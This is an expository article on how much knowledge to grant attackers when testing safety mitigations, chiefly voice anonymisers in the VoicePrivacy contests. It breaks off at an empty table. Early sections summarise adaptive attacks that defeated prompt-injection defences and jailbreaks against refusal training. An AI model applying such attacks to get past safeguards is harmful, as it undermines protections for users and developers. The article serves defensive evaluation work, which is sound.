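# How Much the Attacker Knows: Graded Attackers in Tests of AI Safety Mitigations

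## What it means to say a safety mitigation works

A safety mitigation, or defence, is a measure meant to prevent harmful use of an AI model, a voice recording or a piece of text. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse requests for weapons instructions and using software to disguise a speaker's voice before a recording is made public. Researchers test mitigations by attacking them, and usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the developer can say that the system stops 99% of attacks.

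How much it means to say that a mitigation works depends on who attacked it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that broke most of the twelve language-model defences tested. Two of these defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, guard against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for somebody else. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Ready-made attacks from a public benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against them. When an automated search adapted the attacks to the same defences, the success rate rose above 95% for both.

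Studies of speaker anonymisation, which tries to hide who is talking in a recording, routinely score each defence against a series of attackers who know progressively more about it.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, introduces the idea with a house whose owner might worry about burglars, roommates or guests. Suppose there is a jewellery box in a bedroom drawer. A burglar wants the box (goal), doesn't know which drawer it is in (knowledge), has to get through the front door (access), and has a crowbar and ten minutes (resources). A roommate who wants the same box knows which drawer it is in and is already inside the house. A better lock on the front door helps against the burglar but not the roommate, so the owner has to specify the attacker for "the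 house is secure" to have a definite meaning.

Security researchers divide the parts slightly differently. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, groups capabilities with access, while *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists computational effort separately. Access and resources are worth separating because an attacker can have a lot of one and little of the other. A hobbyist who downloads an open model has complete access to it and perhaps one graphics card, whereas a well-funded group attacking a commercial chatbot may have a data centre but see only the chatbot's replies.

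Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a language model. At the lowest, the attacker sends inputs and reads the text that comes back. At the next, the attacker also sees the scores the model assigns to each possible next word. At the highest, the attacker has the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and can compute exactly how a change to the input would change the output. An attacker who can also retrain the weights has more access still.

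The common labels for attackers don't separate knowledge from access. In NIST's usage, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker can query it but has little or no knowledge of it, and grey-box covers everything in between. Someone who has read every paper about a defence but can access only the model's text output would be called "grey-box", which leaves out most of what a tester would want to know.

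Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model for a scientific reason, which is that without one, a claim of robustness tends to be either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could alter the network's weights. An attack must also fit the threat model to count as a refutation. If a defence is claimed to resist one kind of change to an image, up to a stated size, an attack that uses another kind of change does not refute the claim, though it may be well worth publishing. For the same reason, success rates measured under different threat models or for different goals are not directly comparable, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out.

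Even within one threat model, the measured success rate depends on how the tester counts. Suppose a tester tries three attacks on the same ten forbidden requests, and each attack succeeds on three requests that the other two miss. Each attack has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can try all three succeeds on nine of the ten requests. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each example before averaging, because a real attacker has no reason to stick with one method.

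### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, written without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against that particular defence. Static tests take little effort to run, are repeatable, and allow a quick comparison between two systems. For language models, they often use a stored collection of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Nasr and colleagues object that these prompts worked on some earlier model when they were published, which is weak evidence about a later defence.

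The same objection applies to sophisticated attack software run with its default settings, because its designers tuned it against the defences of their day. Gradient masking, a well-known failure in image recognition, is an example. Many attacks on image classifiers compute a gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to make a mistake more likely. Some defences distort the gradient so that the standard attack fails, but the images that fool the classifier still exist. An attacker who understands the defence can find them by sending the classifier many queries and watching how its answers change, or by changing the quantity that the attack optimises.

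A defence that fails a static test has a serious problem, but passing shows only that it stops the attacks in that test. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of attacks on models that predict how an environment will behave, applies this when grading studies. Under its scheme, a fixed attack on a fixed defence cannot support any claim about an attacker who knows the defence or can keep trying. Carlini and colleagues go further and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. That seems too strong, because many real attackers copy a prompt from a forum and know nothing else. A score against them is informative if it is reported alongside a score against a better-prepared attacker, but misleading if reported alone.

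Security is about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker searches for it deliberately. An adaptive test measures only the best attack the testers found, and an attack may fail because the testers made a mistake in it. The result is therefore an upper bound on the defence's robustness, which a cleverer or more patient attacker could lower.

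### Kerckhoffs's principle

In computer security, the usual answer to how much a tester should assume the attacker knows goes back to *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article on army ciphers by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. The article set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, which is the famous one, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

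Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army has too many people to keep a method secret. If officers carry secret codebooks, they may lose one in any skirmish. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

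Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrets, though people sometimes think it forbids them. Kerckhoffs objects to secrecy about tables, dictionaries and machines, and says explicitly that he does not mean the key. The principle is a rule about what to assume when judging a design, so it does not oblige anyone to publish one. It covers the attacker's knowledge but not their access to the system. A tester who follows it assumes that the attacker knows how a chatbot's developers trained it to refuse, but need not assume that the attacker has a copy of the weights.

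Carlini and colleagues apply the idea to machine learning. They say that any secret a defence relies on must be easy to replace after a leak and impossible for an attacker to work out by querying the system. Random numbers generated anew for every query meet both conditions. Adding the same random value to every output fails the second, because an attacker who knows roughly what an output should have been can find the value by subtraction.

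Kerckhoffs argued that once an enemy has deciphered one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key. He was answering some of his contemporaries, who thought a cipher needed to hold for only three or four hours because battlefield orders soon go out of date. His argument also applies to some extent to jailbreaks. Finding one may take weeks, but the person who finds it can post it, and the next user only needs to paste it in.

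NIST describes a history of image-classifier defences that looked good against relatively weak attackers and then failed against more powerful ones. In 2013 two teams independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers then proposed many defences. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke an early one, defensive distillation, which trains a classifier on the softened outputs of another network. By February 2019 Carlini and colleagues could cite more than fifteen papers exposing faulty evaluations of such defences. The attacks were often not especially hard to build. One team that re-examined defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long re-implementing them as evaluating their security. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences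 are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago, at least against adaptive attacks.

### Refusal training, unlearning and watermarking

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by training it on examples of such requests with suitable replies. The model generally keeps the underlying knowledge, and a jailbreaker tries to extract it.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen piece of knowledge. One way to test whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden is a relearning attack, a short further training run meant to bring it back.

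Watermarking leaves a statistical pattern in generated text so that a detector can recognise the text as machine-made. A secret key determines the pattern, and an attacker may try to remove the pattern or forge it.

### Speaker verification and the equal error rate

Success is easier to define for speech anonymisation, because the attacker always has to decide whether two recordings come from the same person. An anonymiser changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words. To test it, researchers use speaker verification software, which compares an anonymised recording (the trial utterance) with a recording from a known speaker (the enrolment utterance).

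*Anonymizing Speech* (2023), a thesis on designing and evaluating anonymisers, describes how software checks whether two recordings are of the same speaker. The software first turns each recording into a sequence of acoustic measurements. A neural network then condenses the sequence into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a speaker embedding, which should reflect the voice and not such things as the microphone. The software compares the two embeddings and reports a match if their similarity score is above a chosen threshold.

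It can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a same-speaker pair that it rejects, and a false alarm is a different-speaker pair that it accepts. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold θ where the two are equal:

EER = P(miss at θ) = P(false alarm at θ)

Suppose a test has 100 same-speaker pairs and 100 different-speaker pairs. At some threshold, the software wrongly rejects 20 of the same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepts 20 of the different-speaker pairs. Both error rates are 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. Real tests are larger. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), written for a public contest in voice anonymisation, lists 997 same-speaker and 20,653 different-speaker pairs in its evaluation set.

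A lower equal error rate (EER) means a more successful attack. In the contest results reported in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), the EER was 4.6% on unprotected speech and close to 50%, which is no better than chance, for the best anonymiser. The EER does not translate directly into the share of people an attacker would identify. Even an attack with an EER of 20%, which is much better than chance, would produce about 2,000 false matches if it were used at the equal-error threshold to look for one voice among 10,000.

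Some published EERs are above 50%. *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020) reports values from 47% to 58% for an anonymiser facing an attacker who compares its output with ordinary, unprocessed recordings. The best EER an anonymiser can achieve is 50%, because an attacker facing a higher one can reverse every decision and treat a low score as a match. Suppose that the EER in the small example is 60%, so that the software rejects 60 of the 100 same-speaker pairs and accepts 60 of the 100 different-speaker pairs. After the reversal, it wrongly rejects only 40 same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepts only 40 different-speaker pairs, which is an EER of 40%. An anonymiser with an EER of 60% therefore hides the speaker no better than one with an EER of 40%.

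The attacker still has to notice that the scores run backwards, for example by anonymising recordings of known people and checking the results. A value only slightly above 50% may be due to chance, since a test with a few hundred same-speaker pairs can easily be off by two percentage points.

Even an equal error rate (EER) of exactly 50% can hide a signal that an attacker could use. *Anonymizing Speech* gives a simulated example in which the same-speaker scores fall between two clusters of different-speaker scores. No single threshold separates them, and the EER is 50%. If the attacker learns to accept only the middle scores, and the scores are recalibrated to reflect this, the EER drops to 15%. The example is extreme, but the thesis notes that unexpected score patterns are frequent with anonymised speech.

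The attacker's preparation can matter just as much on real recordings. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard anonymiser that raised the EER from about 1% to 52%, which looks like complete success. When the attacker retrained the verification software on similarly anonymised speech, the EER fell to 10.7%.

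## The four attackers used to test speaker anonymisation

Most anonymisers replace the speaker's voice with a target voice, which may belong to a real person or be artificial. The attacker has some ordinary recordings of a known person, called enrolment recordings, and wants to know whether an anonymised recording, called the trial recording, is of the same person. Researchers describe four such attackers. What they know about the anonymiser affects whether they anonymise the enrolment recordings before comparing them with the trial recording, and whether they retrain the verification software on anonymised speech.

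| Attacker | Knows | Enrolment recordings | Verification software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Nothing, not even that anyone has anonymised the trial recording | Left as they are | Trained on ordinary speech |
| Lazy-informed | The anonymiser, but not which target voice each user has | Anonymised, usually with the wrong target voice | Trained on ordinary speech |
| Semi-informed | The same as the lazy-informed attacker | Anonymised, usually with the wrong target voice | Retrained on anonymised speech |
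| Informed | The anonymiser and each user's target voice | Anonymised with the right target voice | Retrained on anonymised speech |

The ignorant attacker compares an ordinary recording with an anonymised one. The two may get a low similarity score because anonymisation changes how everything sounds, even if the anonymised recording still contains plenty of information about the speaker. The lazy-informed attacker removes that difference by running the enrolment recordings through the same anonymiser. Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021) mention in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* that an attacker could also find recordings that are already anonymised and work out from the words who is talking. Both the ignorant and the lazy-informed attacker use software that has only learned to tell ordinary voices apart. The semi-informed attacker retrains the software on anonymised speech so that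 it can learn which traces of a speaker survive.

The lazy-informed and semi-informed attackers know the same things, but the semi-informed attacker does more work. In threat-model terms they differ in resources, although researchers usually present all four attackers as levels of knowledge. Both fit Kerckhoffs's principle fairly well, since the method is public and only the choice of target voice is secret, like a key. The informed attacker also knows which target voice was chosen.

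### The 2019 experiment

Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-Based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (2019) that every earlier study had assumed an attacker who was unaware of the anonymisation. They worried that the apparent protection might depend entirely on keeping the method secret, when an attacker could discover it by inspecting the code on a user's device. They therefore tested an ignorant, a semi-informed and an informed attacker. In preliminary experiments they also tried an attacker who converted only the enrolment recordings, as the lazy-informed attacker does. They left those results out because this attacker did much worse than one who retrained the software, which anyone can do with public data.

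The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a public collection of English audiobook readings. The attackers had 460 hours of speech from 1,172 people for training their verification software. The test used 438 enrolment recordings and 1,496 trial recordings from 29 other people.

Srivastava and colleagues compared three methods of voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound as if another person had said it:

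- VoiceMask stretches or squeezes the frequencies in a recording by a randomly chosen amount. It applies the same distortion from beginning to end, which limits how well it can disguise anyone.
- A method based on vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) sorts short slices of speech into eight classes of similar sounds, and warps each class separately to bring it closer to the target speaker.
- A neural network has one part that extracts the content of a recording and another that extracts the speaker's characteristics. It then combines the content of the user's recording with the characteristics of the target speaker.

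They also compared three ways of choosing the target voice. Everyone can share one voice, each person can pick a voice at random and keep it, or the software can pick a new voice for every recording. The last two used a pool of 100 voices. They tried VoiceMask only with new random settings for each recording, because fixed settings would be too easy to reverse.

The table gives the equal error rates (EERs) for software that uses x-vectors, a kind of speaker embedding produced by a neural network. The software's EER on unprotected speech was 4.31%.

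| Method | Target voice | Ignorant | Semi-informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceMask | New settings for each recording | 28.69% | not reported | 5.01% |
| VTLN | One for everyone | 24.27% | 12.84% | 4.71% |
| VTLN | One per person | 30.99% | 23.37% | 3.91% |
| VTLN | New for each recording | 27.38% | 6.32% | 6.32% |
| Neural network | One for everyone | 27.68% | 13.64% | 4.71% |
| Neural network | One per person | 32.20% | 43.03% | 0.20% |
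| Neural network | New for each recording | 30.59% | 5.42% | 5.52% |

All the methods offered some protection against the ignorant attacker and almost none against the informed one. The biggest gap was for the neural network with one voice per person, which had an EER of 43.03% against the semi-informed attacker and 0.20% against the informed attacker.

Suppose Anna's software always gives her voice 17 and Ben's always gives him voice 62. An informed attacker knows this, so they convert Anna's old recordings to voice 17 and Ben's to voice 62 before comparing them with the anonymised speech. They barely need to recognise Anna, because anything in voice 17 is probably hers. This would explain why the EER is even lower than on unprotected speech, since the assigned voices are easier to tell apart than the speakers' own. *Anonymizing Speech* notes more generally that voice conversion can make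 people easier to link if it gives them very distinctive voices. A semi-informed attacker has to guess the target voice and is right about one time in a hundred. They typically compare Anna in one voice with Anna in another, such as 40 and 17, and the attacker's software scores the two as different people.

Both tests used the same anonymised recordings. The attackers differed in whether they knew which voice had been chosen for each speaker, so the protection came from keeping that choice secret.

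A personal voice isn't a very good key. An attacker could in principle try all 100 voices in the pool. The user also reuses the voice in every recording, so anyone who identifies the speaker in one recording can identify them in the rest. Srivastava and colleagues did not test attacks like these, and they acknowledge that finding the best attacker of a given type is hard.

Even without such attacks, 43.03% is too high an estimate of the protection against a semi-informed attacker. The ignorant attacker achieved an EER of 32.20% against the same anonymiser, and a semi-informed attacker could use the same method. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting the best attack available to someone with a given level of knowledge, which makes the semi-informed attacker's EER at most 32.20%.

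The extra knowledge probably backfired because of how the attacker retrained the software. The attacker copied the users by giving each speaker in the training data one fixed target voice. The software could then learn to tell these speakers apart by their target voices, which doesn't help when the attacker has guessed the wrong voice for Anna.

Choosing a new voice for every recording was the worst option against the semi-informed attacker, even though it sounds like the safest. When each training speaker appears in many voices, the target voice reveals nothing about who is speaking, so the software has to rely on whatever remains of the original speaker. The EER of 5.42% suggests that quite a lot remained. This is better evidence that the conversion leaks the speaker's identity than the 0.20% is, because even a conversion that erased every trace of Anna would fail against someone who knew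 that voice 17 was hers.

The leak occurred even though the same conversion badly damaged the words. Srivastava and colleagues measured this damage with the word error rate, the number of mistakes a speech recogniser makes divided by the number of words spoken. The rate was 9.4% on the original recordings. For the neural network, it was 115.1% with a new voice for every recording and 23.7% with one voice per person. The rate can exceed 100% because words that the recogniser wrongly inserts count as mistakes.

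They repeated the tests with i-vectors, an older, statistical kind of speaker embedding. The ignorant attacker's EER was then between 47% and 51% in six of the seven settings, which looks like complete protection. But an equally ignorant attacker using the newer x-vectors had EERs of 24% to 32%, so the x-vector results don't support their conclusion that anonymisation can fully protect people from an attacker who doesn't know about it.

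### The semi-informed test, step by step

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a public contest in voice anonymisation, began in 2020 and had further editions in 2022, 2024 and 2026. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe the semi-informed test from the 2024 edition, which goes as follows:

1. The attacker gets a copy of the anonymiser and some ordinary recordings of the people they want to identify. In the contest, these are 438 LibriSpeech recordings of 29 people.
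2. The attacker anonymises these enrolment recordings. They don't know which target voices the anonymiser used for the trial recordings, so they let it choose again.
3. The attacker anonymises a large public collection of speech with known speakers. The contest uses 104,014 recordings of 921 people, about 364 hours in all, and the anonymiser makes a separate choice of target voice for each recording.
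4. The attacker trains a verification model on this anonymised collection.
5. The attacker uses this model to compare the trial recordings with the enrolment recordings, averaging the embeddings if there are several enrolment recordings of one person. The EER comes from the similarity scores.

In step 3, the 2020 attacker gave each speaker in the training collection one fixed target voice, as in the 2019 experiment with personal voices. The organisers then found that choosing a target voice separately for each recording produced a lower EER, and Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2022) adopted this method in *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan*. This finding fits the explanation above for the semi-informed attacker's poor result in 2019.

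The rules for users' recordings also changed. In 2020 and 2022, the anonymiser had to give all of a speaker's trial recordings the same target voice, so that listeners could follow a conversation between several people. Since 2024, it has had to treat every recording independently, either by choosing a new voice each time or by using a single voice for everybody. This no longer allows the personal voice that did so well against the semi-informed attacker in 2019.

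Contestants run the attack on their own anonymisers, using scripts from the organisers. The 2026 rules forbid them to change the verification model's design or training settings. The test is adaptive in that the attacker trains on the output of the anonymiser under test. But nobody studies the anonymiser for weak points, and the attack has the same design for every defence.

### Results from the 2020 contest

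The 2020 organisers reported results for ignorant, lazy-informed and semi-informed attackers. Sixteen entries were eligible, and the organisers supplied two more anonymisers as baselines. The EER on unprotected speech averaged 3.29% over all the test sets.

The eighteen anonymisers' averages against the ignorant attacker ranged from 22.56% to 53.37%, and six were above 50%. The organisers also asked 47 native English speakers to rate how similar an anonymised voice was to an original one, and concluded that all the systems hid the speaker well from human listeners. Like the ignorant attacker, these listeners were comparing processed speech with ordinary speech.

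When the attacker anonymised the enrolment recordings too, the EER fell for every system, and the best result was 37.79%. A Kyoto team's entry fell furthest. It had the third-best result against the ignorant attacker, but its EER against the lazy-informed one was 3.75%, almost the same as with no protection. Tomashenko and colleagues explain that its output sounded very different from the original recordings, so an attacker could not match the two directly. However, it built its target voices from the small set of people in the test, not from a large outside pool, and most speakers remained easy to tell apart, so an attacker who put the enrolment recordings through the same process could easily find the matches.

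The ranking of the systems also changed with the attacker. Five entries beat the main baseline against the ignorant attacker and four beat it against the lazy-informed attacker, but no entry did both. A contest that used only the ignorant attacker would have rewarded systems that did not beat the baseline against the lazy-informed one.

After the contest, the organisers tested six of the anonymisers against a semi-informed attacker: both baselines, and entries from the four teams that had provided anonymised training data. All six had substantially lower EERs than before, and the organisers describe the remaining protection as closer to that of unprotected speech, though still better. The main baseline's EER had been above 50% against the ignorant attacker. In the 2022 plan, Tomashenko and colleagues give the same anonymiser an average EER of 11.81% against the stronger version of the semi-informed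 attacker, compared with 3.79% for unprotected speech. The two editions average their test sets differently, so the comparison is approximate, but the drop in the baseline's EER is far too large to be explained by the averaging.

### Why later contests kept only one attacker

Since 2022, the contest has ranked entries using the semi-informed attacker alone. The 2022 plan justifies this choice by describing the semi-informed attack as the strongest known and therefore the most reliable for assessing privacy. Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues give much the same reason in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*. A separate contest for people who build attacks, set out in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), also assumes a semi-informed attacker.

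"Strongest" here excludes the informed attacker. The 2020 organisers considered that case of little practical interest, because an attacker who knows the target voices can identify people as well as from the original speech. To prevent this, they required users to pick a new random voice for each conversation. Srivastava and colleagues also thought an informed attacker was not very realistic, except where everyone shares one target voice.

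Using one attacker makes the contest simpler. In 2024 and 2026 the organisers set minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and ranked the entries in each category by how well they preserved the words and the speaker's emotions. With three attackers, they would have had to decide how much a good result against one should offset a bad result against another. Given how misleading the results against the ignorant attacker were in 2020, the semi-informed attacker is the right choice for a single ranking.

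A single EER hides some useful information, though. Someone worried about a nosy colleague with an old voicemail mostly needs to know how well the anonymiser works against an ignorant attacker, and two anonymisers with the same semi-informed EER could differ a lot on that. Designers also lose a way to diagnose failures. The Kyoto system failed before any retraining, which suggests a much cruder weakness than if it had failed only after retraining. And without an informed attacker, the test can't show how much of the protection depends on keeping the target voice secret.

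The weaker attackers also help check the test. Retraining can fail, and a badly trained attacker makes the defence look stronger than it is. If the semi-informed EER is higher than the lazy-informed one, something has probably gone wrong. The 2026 organisers still collect lazy-informed results for later analysis but don't use them for ranking.

*Listen to the Features* (Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven versions of an anonymiser for the 2026 contest. In the four versions with both results, the semi-informed EER was a little over half the lazy-informed one. The version the paper highlights had a semi-informed EER of 11.43% and a lazy-informed EER of 21.16%. For the other three versions, the attacker's training failed, so there was no semi-informed result. Two of those three had lazy-informed EERs of 46.22% and 44.13%, which would look excellent to a reader who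 mistook them for semi-informed results.

The organisers later fixed a fault in the evaluation software and revised the list of recording pairs. The highlighted version's EER then fell from 11.43% to 8.92%, which is below the contest's lowest threshold.

### The same names for different attackers

Papers on speaker anonymisation do not use the attackers' names consistently. *V-CLOAK* (Deng, Teng and colleagues, 2022) presents an anonymiser that adds small changes to a recording to mislead verification software, while keeping the voice recognisable to people. The paper tests it against "ignorant", "semi-informed" and "informed" attackers. Its ignorant attacker fits the usual definition. Its semi-informed attacker knows that the recording is anonymised but not which anonymiser was used. This attacker enrols clean voices and applies noise-removal software to the trial recording. The VoicePrivacy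 contests have no such attacker, and their semi-informed attacker has a copy of the anonymiser and retrains on its output.

The "informed" attacker in V-Cloak has full knowledge of the anonymiser and uses it on the enrolment recordings. Deng and colleagues don't include retraining the verification software in the attack, so it is closest to what the VoicePrivacy organisers call lazy-informed. A reader who assumed the VoicePrivacy meaning of "informed" would think the anonymiser was tested against an attacker two tiers higher.

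In *Design Choices for X-vector Based Speaker Anonymization*, Srivastava, Tomashenko and colleagues (2020) use a third name, "semi-ignorant", for the lazy-informed attacker, who anonymises the enrolment recordings without retraining. The same attack can therefore be called semi-ignorant, lazy-informed or informed, depending on the paper.

Even within the VoicePrivacy contests, "semi-informed" has meant different things. The training data changed in 2022, and the 2026 edition introduced a much better-prepared attacker. Its verification model builds on one trained on 94,000 hours of ordinary speech, and the organisers trained it further on about 9,000 hours of converted speech from several voice-conversion systems. The attacker then adapts it to the anonymiser under test. The organisers also added pairs of recordings with one from a man and one from a woman, since an attacker can't tell whether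 the anonymiser has changed the speaker's apparent gender.

In 2024, four of the six baseline anonymisers had semi-informed EERs of at least 20%. The 2026 organisers kept four of the six, and only one of those reached 20% in their plan, with 21.28%. Its EER fell to 17.05% after the correction to the evaluation software. The new pairs may account for some of the change, but the shared label "semi-informed" does not make EERs from 2024 and 2026 comparable.

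The 2026 contest also has a multilingual track, in which the attacker adapts the same model separately to French, Spanish, English and German. One baseline had an EER of 22.69% in English and between 45% and 48% in the other three languages. The baseline may hide speakers better in those languages, since it also damages the words more. But the attacker may instead be worse at those languages, because the converted speech used to prepare it came from English recordings.

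## Why the attacker's knowledge does not fix the attack's strength

An attacker's tier limits what they can do, but attackers in the same tier can differ in strength. For example, two semi-informed attackers can have the same copy of an anonymiser and the same recordings, and one can still identify far more speakers because they trained better software.

One way to make this precise is to treat a tier as a set of possible attacks. Let A be the set of all attacks open to someone on a given tier, and let EER(a) be the equal error rate of a particular attack a, after reversing the decisions of any attack with an EER above 50%. The anonymiser's true protection against that tier is the EER of the best attack in the set:

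P(A) = min EER(a), taken over every a in A

*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) defines privacy in the same way, as the lowest error rate among all attackers. Nobody can calculate this minimum, P(A), because A includes attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Testers try only a few attacks, and the lowest EER among those can't be below the lowest among all attacks. Apart from chance, a test can therefore overstate the true protection but not understate it.

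An attacker who learns something new can still do everything they could do before, because they can ignore what they learned. If A₁ is the ignorant attacker's set and A₂ is the semi-informed attacker's, then A₂ contains A₁ and P(A₂) ≤ P(A₁), so true protection can only stay the same or fall as the attacker learns more.

If the EER seems to rise in a test when the attacker knows more, the better-informed attack was probably badly built. The semi-informed attacker's EER of 43.03% in the 2019 experiment therefore had to be lowered to the ignorant attacker's 32.20%. This comparison, which can be called a dominance check, works for any series of tiers. For each tier, the tester looks for a lower EER on any tier below and, if there is one, uses it instead.

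A semi-informed attacker has the anonymiser, so even if they don't know in advance which attack will work best, they can try each one on public recordings of known speakers and keep whichever does better.

The check assumes that a better-informed attacker can do everything a less-informed one can. This assumption fails if, for example, the semi-informed attacker has one graphics card and the ignorant attacker has a data centre. Small reversals may also be due to chance. With about 1,000 same-speaker pairs, the standard error of an EER near 30% is roughly 1.5 percentage points, and it is larger in practice because the pairs come from only a few dozen people.

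### Better-informed attacks that do worse

The better-informed attacker often does worse in tests. *Identity Leakage Through Accent Cues in Voice Anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) tested eight anonymisers with three kinds of speaker embedding, giving 24 comparisons between an ignorant and a lazy-informed attacker. The lazy-informed attacker did worse, with a higher EER, in 11 of them. Most of these gaps were two points or less, but for one anonymiser the EER rose from 32.8% to 36.3%. A lazy-informed attacker can always leave the enrolment recordings unanonymised, as the ignorant attacker does, so the right figure for both tiers is 32.8%.

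The attacker's choice of network made much more difference than the tier. One of the eight anonymisers was B4, a baseline from the 2024 VoicePrivacy contest that turns speech into a sequence of codes and rebuilds it in another voice. A lazy-informed attacker using the contest's type of network had an EER of 49.5% against B4, which looks like perfect anonymity. With a network trained to detect rhythm, intonation and accent, the same attacker had an EER of 32.0%. Moving from ignorant to lazy-informed changed the EER by about two points with either network.

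Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning*, found a similar problem with the semi-informed attack. Their anonymiser could either pick target voices at random or match them to the speaker's gender. Keeping the gender gives the attacker a clue, so it should make the attack easier. But in the 2024 contest's test, the EER was close to 50% when the anonymiser kept the gender and much lower when it didn't.

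Franzreb and colleagues repeated the same-gender test on the contest's recordings with a network that had twice as many channels in its layers, without changing the anonymiser or the attacker's knowledge. The EER fell to 22.4% for one setting of the anonymiser and 17.0% for another.

Franzreb and colleagues also trained two classifiers on the larger network's embeddings, one to identify the original speaker and the other to identify the target voice. The first was wrong 87.8% of the time and the second 8.4%, so the embeddings mostly described the voice that the anonymiser had added. They then penalised the network during training for keeping information about the target voice. For another anonymiser with same-gender target voices, this reduced the EER from 17.4% to 13.9%. It made no clear difference when the target voices were random.

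Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation*, also warn that privacy protection can be overestimated when the attacker's verification system is poorly trained. Researchers who test their own anonymiser must also train the attacker, and they have little incentive to train it well because a weak attacker gives the anonymiser a better score.

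### The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge

The organisers of the VoicePrivacy contests knew that their semi-informed attack was not the strongest of its kind, so in late 2024 they ran a contest for attackers. They chose seven anonymisers from that year's main contest, three baselines and four entries. According to *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan*, the four entries came from the highest privacy category, with EERs of at least 40% against the standard attack.

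The contestants were on the same tier as the standard attacker. They had a description of each anonymiser, original and anonymised versions of the training and enrolment recordings, and the code for the three baselines. They could also use any public model or dataset on an agreed list. Forty-one teams registered and 11 submitted results.

The best attacks lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative reduction of 25% to 44%, depending on the anonymiser. One team had the best attack against six of the seven anonymisers. It started with a network already trained to recognise speakers from ordinary speech and adapted it to each anonymiser's output, whereas the standard attack trains a smaller network using only the anonymised collection. The team needed no special insight into any of the anonymisers, which suggests that attacks tailored to each one's weaknesses could do better still.

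The published figures imply that the ranking also changed. The strongest baseline, B5, began at 34.34%, and the best attack reduced this by 26%, to about 25.4%. The 18-point reduction must have been against one of the four top entries, because losing 18 points would have put any baseline well past the maximum relative reduction of 44%. The top entries began between 40.36% and 42.75%, so the one that lost 18 points started at least six points above B5 and ended no better than it, at about 25% or lower.

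Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that the 2024 contest overestimated the protection of its best anonymisers, but that the best ones still give moderate protection, with EERs above 25%. The second conclusion depends on how strong the contest's attacks were. Within months, *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2025) reported attacks that beat the top contest attacks on all but one of the anonymisers.

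Their method takes advantage of most anonymisers' focus on timbre, the tone quality that makes a voice recognisable on a single vowel. They converted more than a million recordings of known speakers, giving each a voice chosen at random from 99 others, and trained a network to identify the original speakers. Timbre was no longer a reliable clue, so the network had to learn from rhythm, intonation, accent and speaking style.

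Bakari and colleagues also noticed that the contest's standard network did not finish learning under the official training settings. They trained their own versions with a lower learning rate and twice as many passes through the data. Some of the protection measured in 2024 may therefore have come from stopping the attacker's training too early.

### Wording, timing, accent and location

Most attacks in the contests compare the sound of two voices. The organisers acknowledge that their standard attack does not use similarities in what people say. Their data could hardly be used to test an attack that did, because the speakers in LibriSpeech are reading books aloud and don't choose their own words.

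Garg, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Speaker Verification as a Threat to Speaker Anonymization*, used telephone conversations between strangers instead. They anonymised the calls, transcribed them with speech-recognition software, and gave the transcripts to a model trained to recognise people by their vocabulary and style. They tested the model on 1,753 speakers, comparing sets of 5, 10 or 15 utterances. The table gives the EERs when both sides of each comparison were anonymised.

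| Attack | Tier | 5 utterances | 10 utterances | 15 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
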